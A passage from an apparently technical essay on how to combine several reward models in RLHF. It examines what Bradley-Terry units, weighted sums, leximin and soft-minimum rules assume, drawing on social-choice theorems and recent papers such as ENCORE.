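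Perfectly consistent labels also show only the order of the responses. If a language model annotator gives the same verdict every time, its choices contain no noise from which to infer how much better one response is than another. Majority votes have a similar effect, because they turn a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects take majority votes before fitting the reward model, and that the scores then rank responses by how many others they beat in a majority contest (the Copeland rule).

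Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. They call this goal "order consistency" and show that an ordinary classifier can be trained for it without the Bradley-Terry model. The goal is reasonable for a single reward model, but a developer who combines several models trained this way has no reason to expect the differences between their scores to measure how much better one response is than another.

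### What sets the unit in practice

Standard preference datasets don't measure the noise directly. Sun and colleagues note that each response usually appears in only one comparison, so there are about half as many comparisons as responses. A pair with a single label looks unanimous, and the loss for a unanimous pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, without reaching a minimum. The loss is 0.007 at a gap of five points and 0.00005 at ten, so a model that could score every response separately would keep pushing the two scores apart.

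Evidence from other pairs partly prevents the fitted reward gap between two responses from growing without limit. The network scores similar responses similarly, so if annotators' choices on similar pairs were mixed, the best fit has a finite gap. Sun and colleagues prove that if the logistic model holds and the true reward is smooth enough, the fitted differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. They add that the estimates are most dependable for responses fairly close in quality. When the preference rate is near 100%, a tiny change in it means a large change in the gap.

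Training choices also affect the gap. Suppose annotators always agree on a single pair, and the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores. The best-fitting gap is then about 2.1 points with $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.9 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5.8 with $\lambda = 0.001$. Without a penalty, the gap depends on when training stops, and in this simple case each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds a little over two points. Lambert writes that developers most often go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. This is sensible, but a model trained for longer can have a different unit even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

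Annotator consistency has the most direct effect on the fitted reward gaps. Sun and colleagues represent it by a number $\beta$ that multiplies the quality gap, so that an annotator orders two responses correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$. In their example with normally distributed qualities, raising $\beta^2$ times the variance of quality from 1 to 4 raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 78%. If the variance stays fixed, this means doubling $\beta$, which also doubles all the fitted gaps. Hiring more careful annotators for the harm model, or choosing a principle that is easier to judge, would therefore give harm more weight in a plain sum. For example, it is much clearer whether a response contains a swear word than whether it is condescending, so a principle against swearing would get more weight even though swearing is not necessarily the more serious fault.

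### When annotators disagree: the Borda score

So far the noise has been error around a shared true quality. Often, though, annotators choose differently because they have different values. Halpern and colleagues set out what the Bradley-Terry fit does in that case. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and suppose that developers know all these shares and can give each response any score. The Borda score of a response, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist, is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

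$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering any single score slightly must bring no improvement. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. This is true even if nobody's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

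Suppose that three of five annotators rank three new responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers B to C. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B gets the highest fitted score, about 1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

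If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. The scores therefore depend on which alternatives were in the comparison set, and Halpern and colleagues point out that even near-copies of a response can change them. This is a problem in practice because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy Halpern and colleagues describe is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

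A gap between fitted scores can therefore reflect how many people agree instead of how much they care. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer a chatty answer and 40% find it unbearable, the chatty answer gets the same lead as it would if the 40% barely minded. The gap can also point in the wrong direction. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model whose score must be a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. The best overall fit may get that pair of answers wrong in order to fit other pairs.

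### Spelling errors and medical errors

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. They prove that no training method that uses only binary comparisons can always select the language model the developer would most prefer. In their proof, two language models differ on two prompts, and each model gives the better response to one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers provide identical comparison data, so any method must select the same language model for both, which is the wrong choice for one developer.

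The proof also works with principles in place of prompts. Two developers can agree that response A is more helpful and response B is less harmful, and provide the same labels for both reward models, but disagree about which response is better overall. No formula applied to those labels can match both developers' overall judgments.

Choice frequencies show how easy a difference is to recognise, and an easily recognised difference may be trivial. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the better response differs only in avoiding an obvious spelling error. In the second, the better response gives accurate health information where its rival gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. The example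 answers a possible defence of Bradley-Terry, which is that the theorem treats labels as error-free, whereas repeated noisy choices do contain information about strength. I think it is the strongest reason to reject the face-value reading.

To measure importance directly, they asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers made over 25,000 such judgements on response pairs from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The labellers reported that each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Training then fits the score difference to the stated amount by least squares:

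$$\min_r \sum_j \big(r(x_j,y'_j)-r(x_j,y_j)-w_j\big)^2,$$

where $w_j$ is the amount the labeller would pay to move from $y_j$ to $y'_j$.

A model trained on the payment amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with 56% lower squared error than one trained on comparisons alone. The amounts therefore contain a learnable signal that the comparisons lack, although a model trained on payments naturally has an advantage at predicting payments. Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry, because the model makes an assumption about the noise on a given pair, not about how gaps are distributed across pairs.

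The downstream tests compare the new payment-based method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the most direct test, labellers stated their overall preference between two policies that differed on only three prompts. The payment-based method favoured the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

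Whitfill and Slocum then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the real payment data. Both methods favoured the better response about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). When pairs were weighted by the stated payments, the new method did better (56.7% against 52.8%), but it did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%), as we would expect if training had shifted effort from minor improvements to important ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. In a simulation where the labels were the exact score gaps of another reward model, the average reward was 50% higher than with DPO, which shows how useful strength information is when it contains no error.

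### Does money measure value?

The method assumes that five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar to the person answering, which economists call quasi-linear utility. This assumption is plausible for small sums, but less so for a response that could cause serious injury, where the labeller's budget may limit the answer more than the stakes do. A labeller who would pay $20 to avoid bad medical advice may also offer less to protect a stranger from it, and avoiding harm often means protecting strangers.

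No labeller actually paid any money. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but that research concerned other goods. They also combined two kinds of question, asking some labellers for amounts of money and others for the value of each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1. The labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

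Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's dollar amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts, because a dollar means more to some people than to others. This adjustment raises a problem familiar from reward models. They justify the division with their theorem that multiplying a reward function by a constant changes nothing, but the theorem covers a single constant for the whole function, whereas they use a different one for each labeller before pooling the data. If one labeller offers ten times as much as another, the adjustment removes the difference whether it comes from wealth, from caring more or from having received more serious prompts.

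Despite these weaknesses, payments could give the two reward models a common unit if the same person priced a gain in helpfulness and a loss in avoiding harm, and a dollar had the same value in both answers. Each model's offset would still be arbitrary, because a payment is for moving from one response to another. The scores would therefore have a cardinal, unit-comparable information basis.

### How much can comparisons lose?

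Whitfill and Slocum consider a single developer's preferences. When the aim is to serve many people, even choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly can fail to show which response is better on average. Suppose that four in five people prefer response Z by 0.5 points, and the rest prefer Y by 5 points. About 38% of the first group choose Y because of noise, and almost everyone in the second group does. The choices split 50–50, just as they would if everybody were indifferent, yet the average person gains 0.6 points from Y. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at the top, so a very strong preference makes someone only slightly more likely to choose a response than a fairly strong one does.

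Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that people choose the first of two responses with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_1-u_2))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. The **distortion** of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that average utility could be as little as a third of the best achievable.

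| Method | Distortion with no limit on changing the starting model | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without any bound |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

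Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward model and instead looks for a policy that does as well as possible in comparisons against any rival policy. When each person makes only one comparison, there are populations for which the best achievable average utility is at least $\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$ times what any method can guarantee, however many people take part. At $\beta = 5$, where someone with the largest possible difference in utility chooses correctly 99% of the time, this ratio is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee these populations more than about 40% of the achievable average utility.

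The worst results for RLHF arise when the KL limit keeps the policy close to its starting model, and the unbounded case also requires correlated sampling of the two responses in a comparison. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the exponential result for RLHF with clipped rewards. A later version of the paper, whose title includes the phrase "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" in reference to RLHF, focuses on the mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those the starting model tends to write. All of these figures are for worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical reward model loses.

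Defining distortion also requires more information than the choices contain. To average utilities, Gölz and colleagues must assume that a gain of 0.1 means the same for everyone, and they give everyone the same $\beta$. If some people are more decisive than others, we can't separate decisiveness from strength of preference using the data.

### What richer questions add

Gölz and colleagues note that if one person compared every pair many times independently, the results would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant and reduce the distortion to 1. Much less data may be enough, since Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that two comparisons per annotator can identify the distribution of preference types in a population, provided that rewards depend on known features of the responses and some further conditions hold. Developers could then optimise the average, the product or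 any other welfare function of people's utilities.

A second answer from each person helps because it shows which preferences occur together. Imagine one population in which everyone is indifferent between two responses, and another that is evenly split between strong supporters of each. With one answer per person, both populations split 50–50. If we ask again about a similar pair, indifferent people will often switch sides, while strong supporters won't. Asking about the same pair twice is less useful, since people may just repeat their first answer from memory. The training method must also keep each person's answers together. RLHF and Nash learning pool everyone's answers, and Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound of about $\beta/2$ still applies to both methods even when each person gives several comparisons.

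Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can achieve something similar. Halpern and colleagues describe a result where this change makes a model of people's underlying utilities almost completely identifiable, again under structural conditions. They also mention response times, which can show how strong a preference is without an extra question, since people tend to decide faster when the difference is large. But people can also decide quickly because one response has an obvious spelling error, so a fast answer doesn't show that the difference is important.

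Annotators can also grade responses or say how much better one is. According to Lambert, developers usually discard this information and keep only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception, with a training loss that required a larger score gap when annotators had reported a stronger preference. If the chosen response had a grade of 5 and the rejected one a grade of 2, the loss subtracted a margin of 3 from their score difference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. That result concerned a single reward model's performance, so it doesn't show whether margins would help put several models on a common scale. They could do so only if a one-grade difference meant the same on every principle.

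Two comparisons per person, best-of-three choices and response times all provide more information about preferences within one principle. But if annotators judge helpfulness and harm in separate sessions, none of these methods shows how much extra helpfulness would justify a given increase in harm. To measure that trade-off, some annotators have to consider both together, for example by choosing between a more helpful response and a safer one.

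## What does adding rewards assume?

Which of two responses has the higher sum depends only on the gaps between their scores. If we add a separate offset $a_i$ to each model's scores, the difference between the totals for $y$ and $z$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a_i+r_i(y)\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a_i+r_i(z)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_i(y)-r_i(z)\big].$$

The offsets cancel, so the sum requires no information about levels. It does require unit comparability, because it weighs gains on one model against losses on another. The table shows what happens to the totals of the three invented responses, which scored (6, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 2.5) for helpfulness and avoiding harm.

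| Change to the scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **7** | 6 | 6.5 |
| Add 10 to the harm-avoidance scores | **17** | 16 | 16.5 |
| Multiply the harm-avoidance scores by 5 | 11 | **18** | 16.5 |
| Take the square root of every score | 3.45 | 3.46 | **3.58** |

Adding 10 raises all three totals equally. Multiplying by 5 turns B's two-point lead over A on avoiding harm into a ten-point lead, which outweighs its three-point deficit on helpfulness. Smaller factors also change the ranking, since C overtakes A at a factor of 4/3 and B overtakes C at 2.

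Taking square roots keeps all six scores in the same order but shrinks gaps between high scores more than gaps between low ones. Before the change, C trails A by 2 points on helpfulness and leads by 1.5 on avoiding harm, so A has the higher sum. Afterwards, C trails by 0.45 and leads by 0.58, which gives C the higher sum. Adding rewards therefore requires more than a shared ordinal scale.

A developer might prefer to add the square roots of the scores, so that very high scores count for less. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, prove that adding transformed scores requires their units to be comparable after the transformation. They find this hard to justify unless the transformation only changes the offset and unit. It is even harder to justify if offsets are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to the harm-avoidance scores before taking roots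 makes the totals 5.77, 5.34 and 5.54, which puts A first again instead of C.

### Why free offsets lead to the sum

Other rules also ignore offsets, but two further conditions leave only the sum. Weak Pareto requires a response that scores higher on every model to rank higher. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when the models swap scores, so (6, 1) ranks level with (1, 6). d'Aspremont and Gevers show that a rule must be the unweighted sum if it meets both conditions, compares responses using only their own scores, and is invariant to separate offsets and a common unit.

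The short proof comes from Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a study of decisions under uncertainty, and d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted the proof to social choice in 1977. We can illustrate it for two models using response A and a new response D with the same total.

| Step | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the original scores | (6, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Put each response's scores in increasing order | (1, 6) | (3, 4) |
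| Subtract 1 from the first scores and 4 from the second | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Put the scores in increasing order again | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Anonymity allows the reordering, and invariance allows the subtraction because we subtract the same number from both responses in each column. The responses end up with identical scores, so they tie. Since no step changed their ranking, A and D were tied from the start. With more models, we repeat the two steps, at most once per model, until every score is zero.

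A totals 7 and B totals 6. Lowering both of A's scores by half a point gives (5.5, 0.5), which also totals 6, so it ranks level with B by the first part of the proof. A scores higher than (5.5, 0.5) on both models, so weak Pareto ranks A above it, and therefore above B.

The proof never changes the unit, so Blackorby and colleagues state the theorem letting only the offsets vary. Anonymity introduces the comparison between units, because it makes a two-point lead on one reward model exactly cancel a two-point lead on the other. A developer has to justify this one-to-one exchange rate some other way.

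A and D rank equally even though A's lowest score is 1 and D's is 3. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that many authors criticise the sum for ignoring how levels are distributed, and trace this feature to the invariance condition. With free offsets, we can't tell whether A's 1 is a low score.

There are also arguments for the sum that don't depend on ignorance about levels. Suppose that we can compare both levels and gains across at least three models. Blackorby and colleagues report a theorem that the sum is then the only rule that

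- meets anonymity and a stronger Pareto condition, under which a gain on one model is enough if no other score falls,
- is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in scores can't reverse a strict ranking, and
- ignores any model on which two responses tie.

The last condition seems reasonable for reward models, because if two responses are equally factual, how factual they are shouldn't affect which is better overall. But a developer might want it to, for instance if helpfulness matters less when both responses are false.

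Another way to derive the sum is to assume that raising a score by a given amount is equally good whichever model receives the increase. Combined with weak Pareto, this yields the sum without any invariance condition. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people will find the assumption appealing as a principle of equity. For a developer, it amounts to assuming the one-to-one exchange rate directly.

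### Weights are exchange rates

Developers have good reason to drop anonymity, because helpfulness and avoiding harm need not count equally. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, even without anonymity, weak Pareto and free offsets imply nonnegative weights, at least one of them positive, such that a response with a higher weighted sum of rewards ranks higher. Since only differences in reward matter, the trade-off between two models' rewards is the same at every reward level.

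This result doesn't determine how to rank responses whose weighted sums are equal. For example, a developer could rank responses by harm alone, giving helpfulness zero weight, and use helpfulness only to break ties. Assuming continuity rules this out, so the ranking must follow the weighted sum exactly. If the models share a common unit, we can instead assume that for any two models, some loss on one exactly offsets some gain on the other. All the weights must then be positive.

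A weighted sum can't combine several reward models if each model's unit can be chosen freely and the ranking must not depend on that choice. If two models had positive weights, we could scale up one model's scores until its gaps outweighed the other's and reversed the ranking. So only one model can have a positive weight, and the ranking follows that model whenever it scores two options differently. This is a version of Arrow's dictatorship result.

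With weights $w_1$ for helpfulness and $w_2$ for avoiding harm, one point of harm avoidance is worth $w_2/w_1$ points of helpfulness. If a model's scores are multiplied by $b_i$, its weight has to change to

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i}{b_i}$$

to keep the same trade-off. A weight of 2 therefore has no meaning until both units are fixed, just as a price of 2 has no meaning without a currency.

In our example, a weight of 2 on avoiding harm gives A a total of 8 and gives B and C 9 each. Suppose the developer retrains the harm model with more consistent annotators and all its scores double. The same weight of 2 then gives totals of 10, 15 and 14, so B is now ahead of C. To keep the old trade-off, the developer has to lower the weight to 1. Rescaling the weights to add up to one doesn't help, because it changes both weights in the same proportion.

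Recording the judgement behind the weight would be safer. Here, the judgement is that C's lead over B on helpfulness exactly makes up for its lower score on avoiding harm. The developer can then score B and C again after each retraining and work out the new weight.

### Adding scores learned from comparisons

The sum suits Bradley-Terry scores better than the minimum or the product, because each model's arbitrary offset for a prompt cancels when we compare the sums for two responses to that prompt.

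The unit is harder to defend. A fitted score measures quality in units of annotator noise, so a plain sum treats these units as equally important across reward models. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in a similar unit, the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest change a person can detect. Psychologists usually define it as the change that people detect 75% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference rate corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points on every reward model, so adding the scores amounts to counting just-noticeable differences.

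Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) defend Edgeworth's idea in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. They derive a weighted sum in which each person's weight is the inverse of their detection threshold, so more sensitive people count for more. This weighting often matches moral intuition. For example, a disabled person may notice every extra hundred metres between a parking space and a door, while a healthy person barely notices the distance. A rich person is less likely than a poor one to notice the loss of $100.

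Argenziano and Gilboa separate measuring people's gains and losses from the moral claim that they matter equally. People's choices can show that one person gains two noticeable steps while another loses one, but society could still care more about the loss. To give the steps equal importance, they need another axiom, which says that when a change affects only one person, society must prefer one option to the other exactly when that person does.

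For reward models, the corresponding axiom would be that if two responses differ on only one principle, the difference matters overall exactly when annotators can detect it. This is much less plausible, since a spelling error is easy to detect but hardly matters. In the parking example, the person who notices the distance also has to walk it, so noticing is some evidence of need. Annotators who judge harm are usually not the people harmed, and their sensitivity shows how well they can spot harm.

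### Fitting weights to overall judgements

Developers can get the exchange rate from annotators who compare whole responses, all things considered. They keep the reward models fixed and look for the weights that best predict these choices:

$$P(y\succ z)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[r_i(y)-r_i(z)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose 73% of annotators prefer B to A overall, and they split evenly between B and C. The first result gives $2w_2-3w_1=1$ and the second gives $0.5w_2=w_1$, so the weights are 1 for helpfulness and 2 for avoiding harm. If the harm model's scores had been twice as large, its fitted weight would have been 1, so the fit corrects for arbitrary units. The ratio of the weights gives the exchange rate, and their overall size reflects how consistent the annotators are.

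Perfectly consistent annotators give less precise information. If they all prefer B to both A and C, we learn only that a point of harm avoidance is worth more than two points of helpfulness. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear program in this case to find weights that agree with every recorded preference, and a Bradley-Terry fit when preferences are noisy. More comparisons narrow the range of acceptable weights, especially if they involve close trade-offs.

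A developer who has a trusted overall reward can fit weights to its scores. *PoEM* (2026) does this by regression after centring the rewards, since a term that depends only on the prompt does not change the best policy. The regression recovers the true weights if the overall reward is a weighted sum and the example responses vary enough to separate its parts. Otherwise it gives a linear approximation. For example, if helpful responses in the data were always harmless too, the regression could not determine how the overall reward weighs helpfulness against harmlessness.

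### Weighting safety rules by entropy

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set weights without fitting them to overall comparisons. They chose ten safety rules from a pool of 100, such as avoiding stereotypes based on race, gender or sexual orientation. The language model Llama3-70B-Instruct then rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on each rule. People had already chosen the better response in each pair.

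For each rule, Li and colleagues calculated the entropy of the ratings, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible values. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

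$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly entropy counts and is 2 by default. A rule with an entropy of 1 then gets about 1.6 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model with one output per rule and tested the weighted sum of the outputs on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

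| Weights | Accuracy, first base model | Accuracy, second base model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based (ENCORE) | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| Chosen by a trained network | 86.0% | not given |
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |

Most of the first model's gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, which uses prompts that a model should decline to answer. Accuracy on that task rose from 79.4% to 91.9%, while no other task changed by more than two points. With the second base model, equal weights did worse than random ones, so they are a weak baseline.

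As a theoretical justification, Li and colleagues also prove that a rule gets almost no weight in a Bradley-Terry fit if it doesn't rate preferred responses above rejected ones. They describe such a rule as "maximally entropic", but having high entropy is different from failing to predict preferences. A rule could use the ratings 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 equally often, which gives it high entropy, and still rate the preferred response higher every time. Reversing a rule's ratings would turn good predictions into bad ones without changing its entropy.

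The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore an empirical regularity. *ENCORE* (2025), an extended version of the paper, found it again with a smaller rating model (−0.94) and with 20 rules (−0.89). *ENCORE* also considers a rule that gives every response the same rating and so would get the highest weight, but calls this unlikely. Such a rule would be harmless in a sum anyway, because a constant rating cancels like any other offset.

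Entropy-based weights also don't convert ratings from different rules into a common unit. Suppose a rule gives only ratings of 0.5 and 0.6, and someone relabels these as 0 and 1. The gap between them becomes ten times as large, so the weight should fall to a tenth to preserve the trade-off with other rules. But the weight stays the same because relabeling doesn't change the entropy. ENCORE therefore relies on the rating instructions, which define 0 as the lowest quality and 1 as the highest, to make the units comparable across rules.

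### Importance or prediction?

Li and colleagues write that their weights show the "relative importance and reliability" of the safety rules, but their evidence supports only the claim about reliability. If discrimination is hard for the rating model to judge and the ratings spread widely, the rule against discrimination gets less weight, even though discrimination matters just as much. The RewardBench results don't show whether the weights reflect importance, because they measure how well the weighted sum predicts labels.

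Weights fitted to overall comparisons come closer to measuring importance, since annotators weigh the principles against each other. But these weights also depend on how accurate the scores are. If half the variation in a harm score is random error, a least-squares fit roughly halves its weight, provided the other scores are unrelated to it. This makes sense for prediction, because a noisy score should change our estimate less. The lower weight reflects error in the score rather than less concern for harm, so a developer should try to improve the harm model.

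Even an accurately fitted weight describes what annotators chose, which a developer may not be able to endorse, as with the weight for sycophancy in Williams's experiment. The developer can treat a fitted weight as a judgement of importance only if they have examined the trade-offs it implies and are willing to defend them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) interprets weights as the importance of each dimension, but argues that they depend on the prompt and on the two responses compared. For a factual question, accuracy should count far more than politeness. Letting weights vary by prompt causes no difficulty, because all responses to the same prompt are still scored with the same weights.

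Letting the weights vary by pair can make a ranking impossible. Suppose helpfulness always has a weight of 1, but avoiding harm has a weight of 1 when comparing A with B, 3 when comparing B with C, and 2 when comparing C with A. Then A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, a cycle that no single reward score can represent.

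## What does taking the lowest reward assume?

The minimum rule ranks responses by their weakest scores. One response's weakest score may come from the helpfulness model and another's from the harm model, so the rule requires level comparability. It doesn't require comparable gains, because the size of the gap between two scores never affects the result. If we apply the same increasing transformation $\phi$ to every score on every model, each response's lowest score remains its lowest:

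$$\min_i \phi\big(r_i(y)\big)=\phi\big(\min_i r_i(y)\big)$$

Since $\phi$ also preserves the order of the responses' minima, the ranking stays the same. The table gives the lowest score of each of the three invented responses, which scored (6, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 2.5) for helpfulness and avoiding harm.

| Change to the scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | **3** | 2.5 |
| Take the square root of every score | 1 | **1.73** | 1.58 |
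| Take the exponential of every score | 2.7 | **20.1** | 12.2 |
| Add 10 to the harm-avoidance scores | **6** | 3 | 4 |
| Multiply the harm-avoidance scores by 5 | **5** | 3 | 4 |

The minimum therefore suits verbal grades such as "fair" and "good", provided annotators apply the same standards to every principle. A developer can rank responses by their worst grade without knowing how large the steps between grades are, but a ranking by sum would depend on those sizes.

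Adding a constant to only one model's scores can change the ranking. Before the change, no response scored higher on harm avoidance than on helpfulness, so the rule ranked the responses by harm avoidance alone. After we add 10 to the harm-avoidance scores, every response's lowest score is its helpfulness score, so the rule ranks them by helpfulness alone. With constants between 0 and 10, both models can affect the ranking. B comes first if the constant is below 0.5, C if it is between 0.5 and 3, and A if it is above 3. A developer may choose the minimum to guard against weakness on any principle, but if one model's scores are always lower than the others', the rule guards only against weakness on that model's principle.

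### Why a common ordinal scale leads to leximin

The plain minimum is flawed because it ignores every score except the lowest, so it ranks (3, 3) level with (3, 5). If a third model, for accuracy, gave A, B and C 0.5 each, all three would tie. Leximin avoids this by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest if those are equal too, and so on. In the accuracy example, it would compare the second-lowest scores, 1, 3 and 2.5, and put B first.

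d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that leximin is the only rule that works on a common ordinal scale and meets a short list of conditions. Three of them are familiar from the sum: the rule compares two responses using only their own scores, treats all models alike (anonymity), and ranks a response higher if it gains on one model and loses on none (strong Pareto). The other two are:

- **Separability.** A model that gives every response the same score has no influence on the ranking, whatever that score is.
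- **Minimal equity.** The rule is not leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which compares the highest scores first.

Two responses show why so few rules are left. Response D from the previous section scored (3, 4), and anonymity lets us write A's scores as (1, 6). Moving from A to D raises the lower score and reduces the higher one. A common ordinal scale records only that 1 < 3 < 4 < 6, so we can relabel these scores as 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1,000. If D ranks above A, then (1.01, 1.02) must rank above (1, 1,000). So a rule that favours the lower score in one such conflict must favour it in all of them, however little the lower score rises and however much the higher one falls.

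Likewise, a rule that favours the higher-scoring model in one case must do so in every case, which leads to leximax. A and D can't tie either. If they did, (3, 5) would also tie with A, because the scores 1, 3, 5 and 6 have the same order as 1, 3, 4 and 6. It would then tie with D as well, but (3, 5) is better than D by strong Pareto.

Separability, the requirement that a model scoring all responses equally should not affect their ranking, matters once there are more than two models. Ranking responses by their median score also gives the same order when the same increasing transformation is applied to every model's scores. But a third model that scores all responses equally can change that order by determining which score is in the middle.

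d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves call this favouring of the worst-off extreme, and the effect grows with the number of models. If a developer used leximin with 89 criteria, as many as Gaebler and colleagues used in their experiments, a tiny gain on the lowest-scoring criterion would outweigh large losses on the other 88, provided it stayed the lowest.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also show that leximin follows from the three familiar conditions and a rule that always favours the lower-scoring side in a two-way conflict, without assuming that gains are incomparable. A developer whose scale allows gains to be compared can therefore still choose leximin, but needs a moral argument for it.

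### Between the minimum and the sum

Suppose the models share both an offset and a unit, so that we can compare levels as well as gains. We might expect many compromises between the sum and the minimum to become available. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers report that, with at least three models, very few do. Strong Pareto, separability and a weak symmetry condition, under which no model always overrules another, leave only leximin, leximax and weighted sums with positive weights. (The theorem doesn't say how to break ties between equal weighted sums.)

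A developer who wants a compromise therefore has to give something up. If they give up separability, one option is to compute several weighted averages of each response's scores and keep the lowest. With weights of 35% and 65%, and then 65% and 35%, A gets 2.75, B gets 3 and C gets 3.03, so C comes first. The survey describes a family of such rules, ranging from the average, which uses a single set of weights, to the minimum, which uses every possible set.

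Another option keeps separability but uses the exact size of a point. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the following rule for several reward models that estimate the same quality:

$$\tilde r(y)=-\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-r_i(y)/\beta}\Big)$$

In their derivation, an adversary shifts weight towards the lower scores but incurs a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from equal weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula becomes the minimum. As $\beta$ grows, the formula approaches the average, which ranks responses in the same order as the sum.

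| Value of $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (the minimum) | 1 | **3** | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 3 | **3.11** |
| 20 | **3.34** | 3 | 3.24 |
| Very large (the average) | **3.5** | 3 | 3.25 |

This "soft minimum" needs more information than the sum or the minimum. Doubling every score on both models would not change either of those rankings, but it affects the soft-minimum ranking in the same way as halving $\beta$. At $\beta=2$, doubling the scores would put B narrowly ahead of C. Choosing $\beta$ therefore means deciding how much a one-point difference matters, as well as putting the models on the same scale.

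### The lowest of several Bradley-Terry scores

Training on comparisons doesn't determine the constant that each reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt, so which model gives a response its lowest score is an artefact of training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write in *Helping or Herding?* that if reward models end up with different constants, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless".

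If the harm model's offset is high for medical questions and low for legal ones, the minimum may rank medical answers by helpfulness alone and legal answers by harm avoidance alone. The policy would then learn different priorities for the two subjects, even though no annotator or developer chose them.

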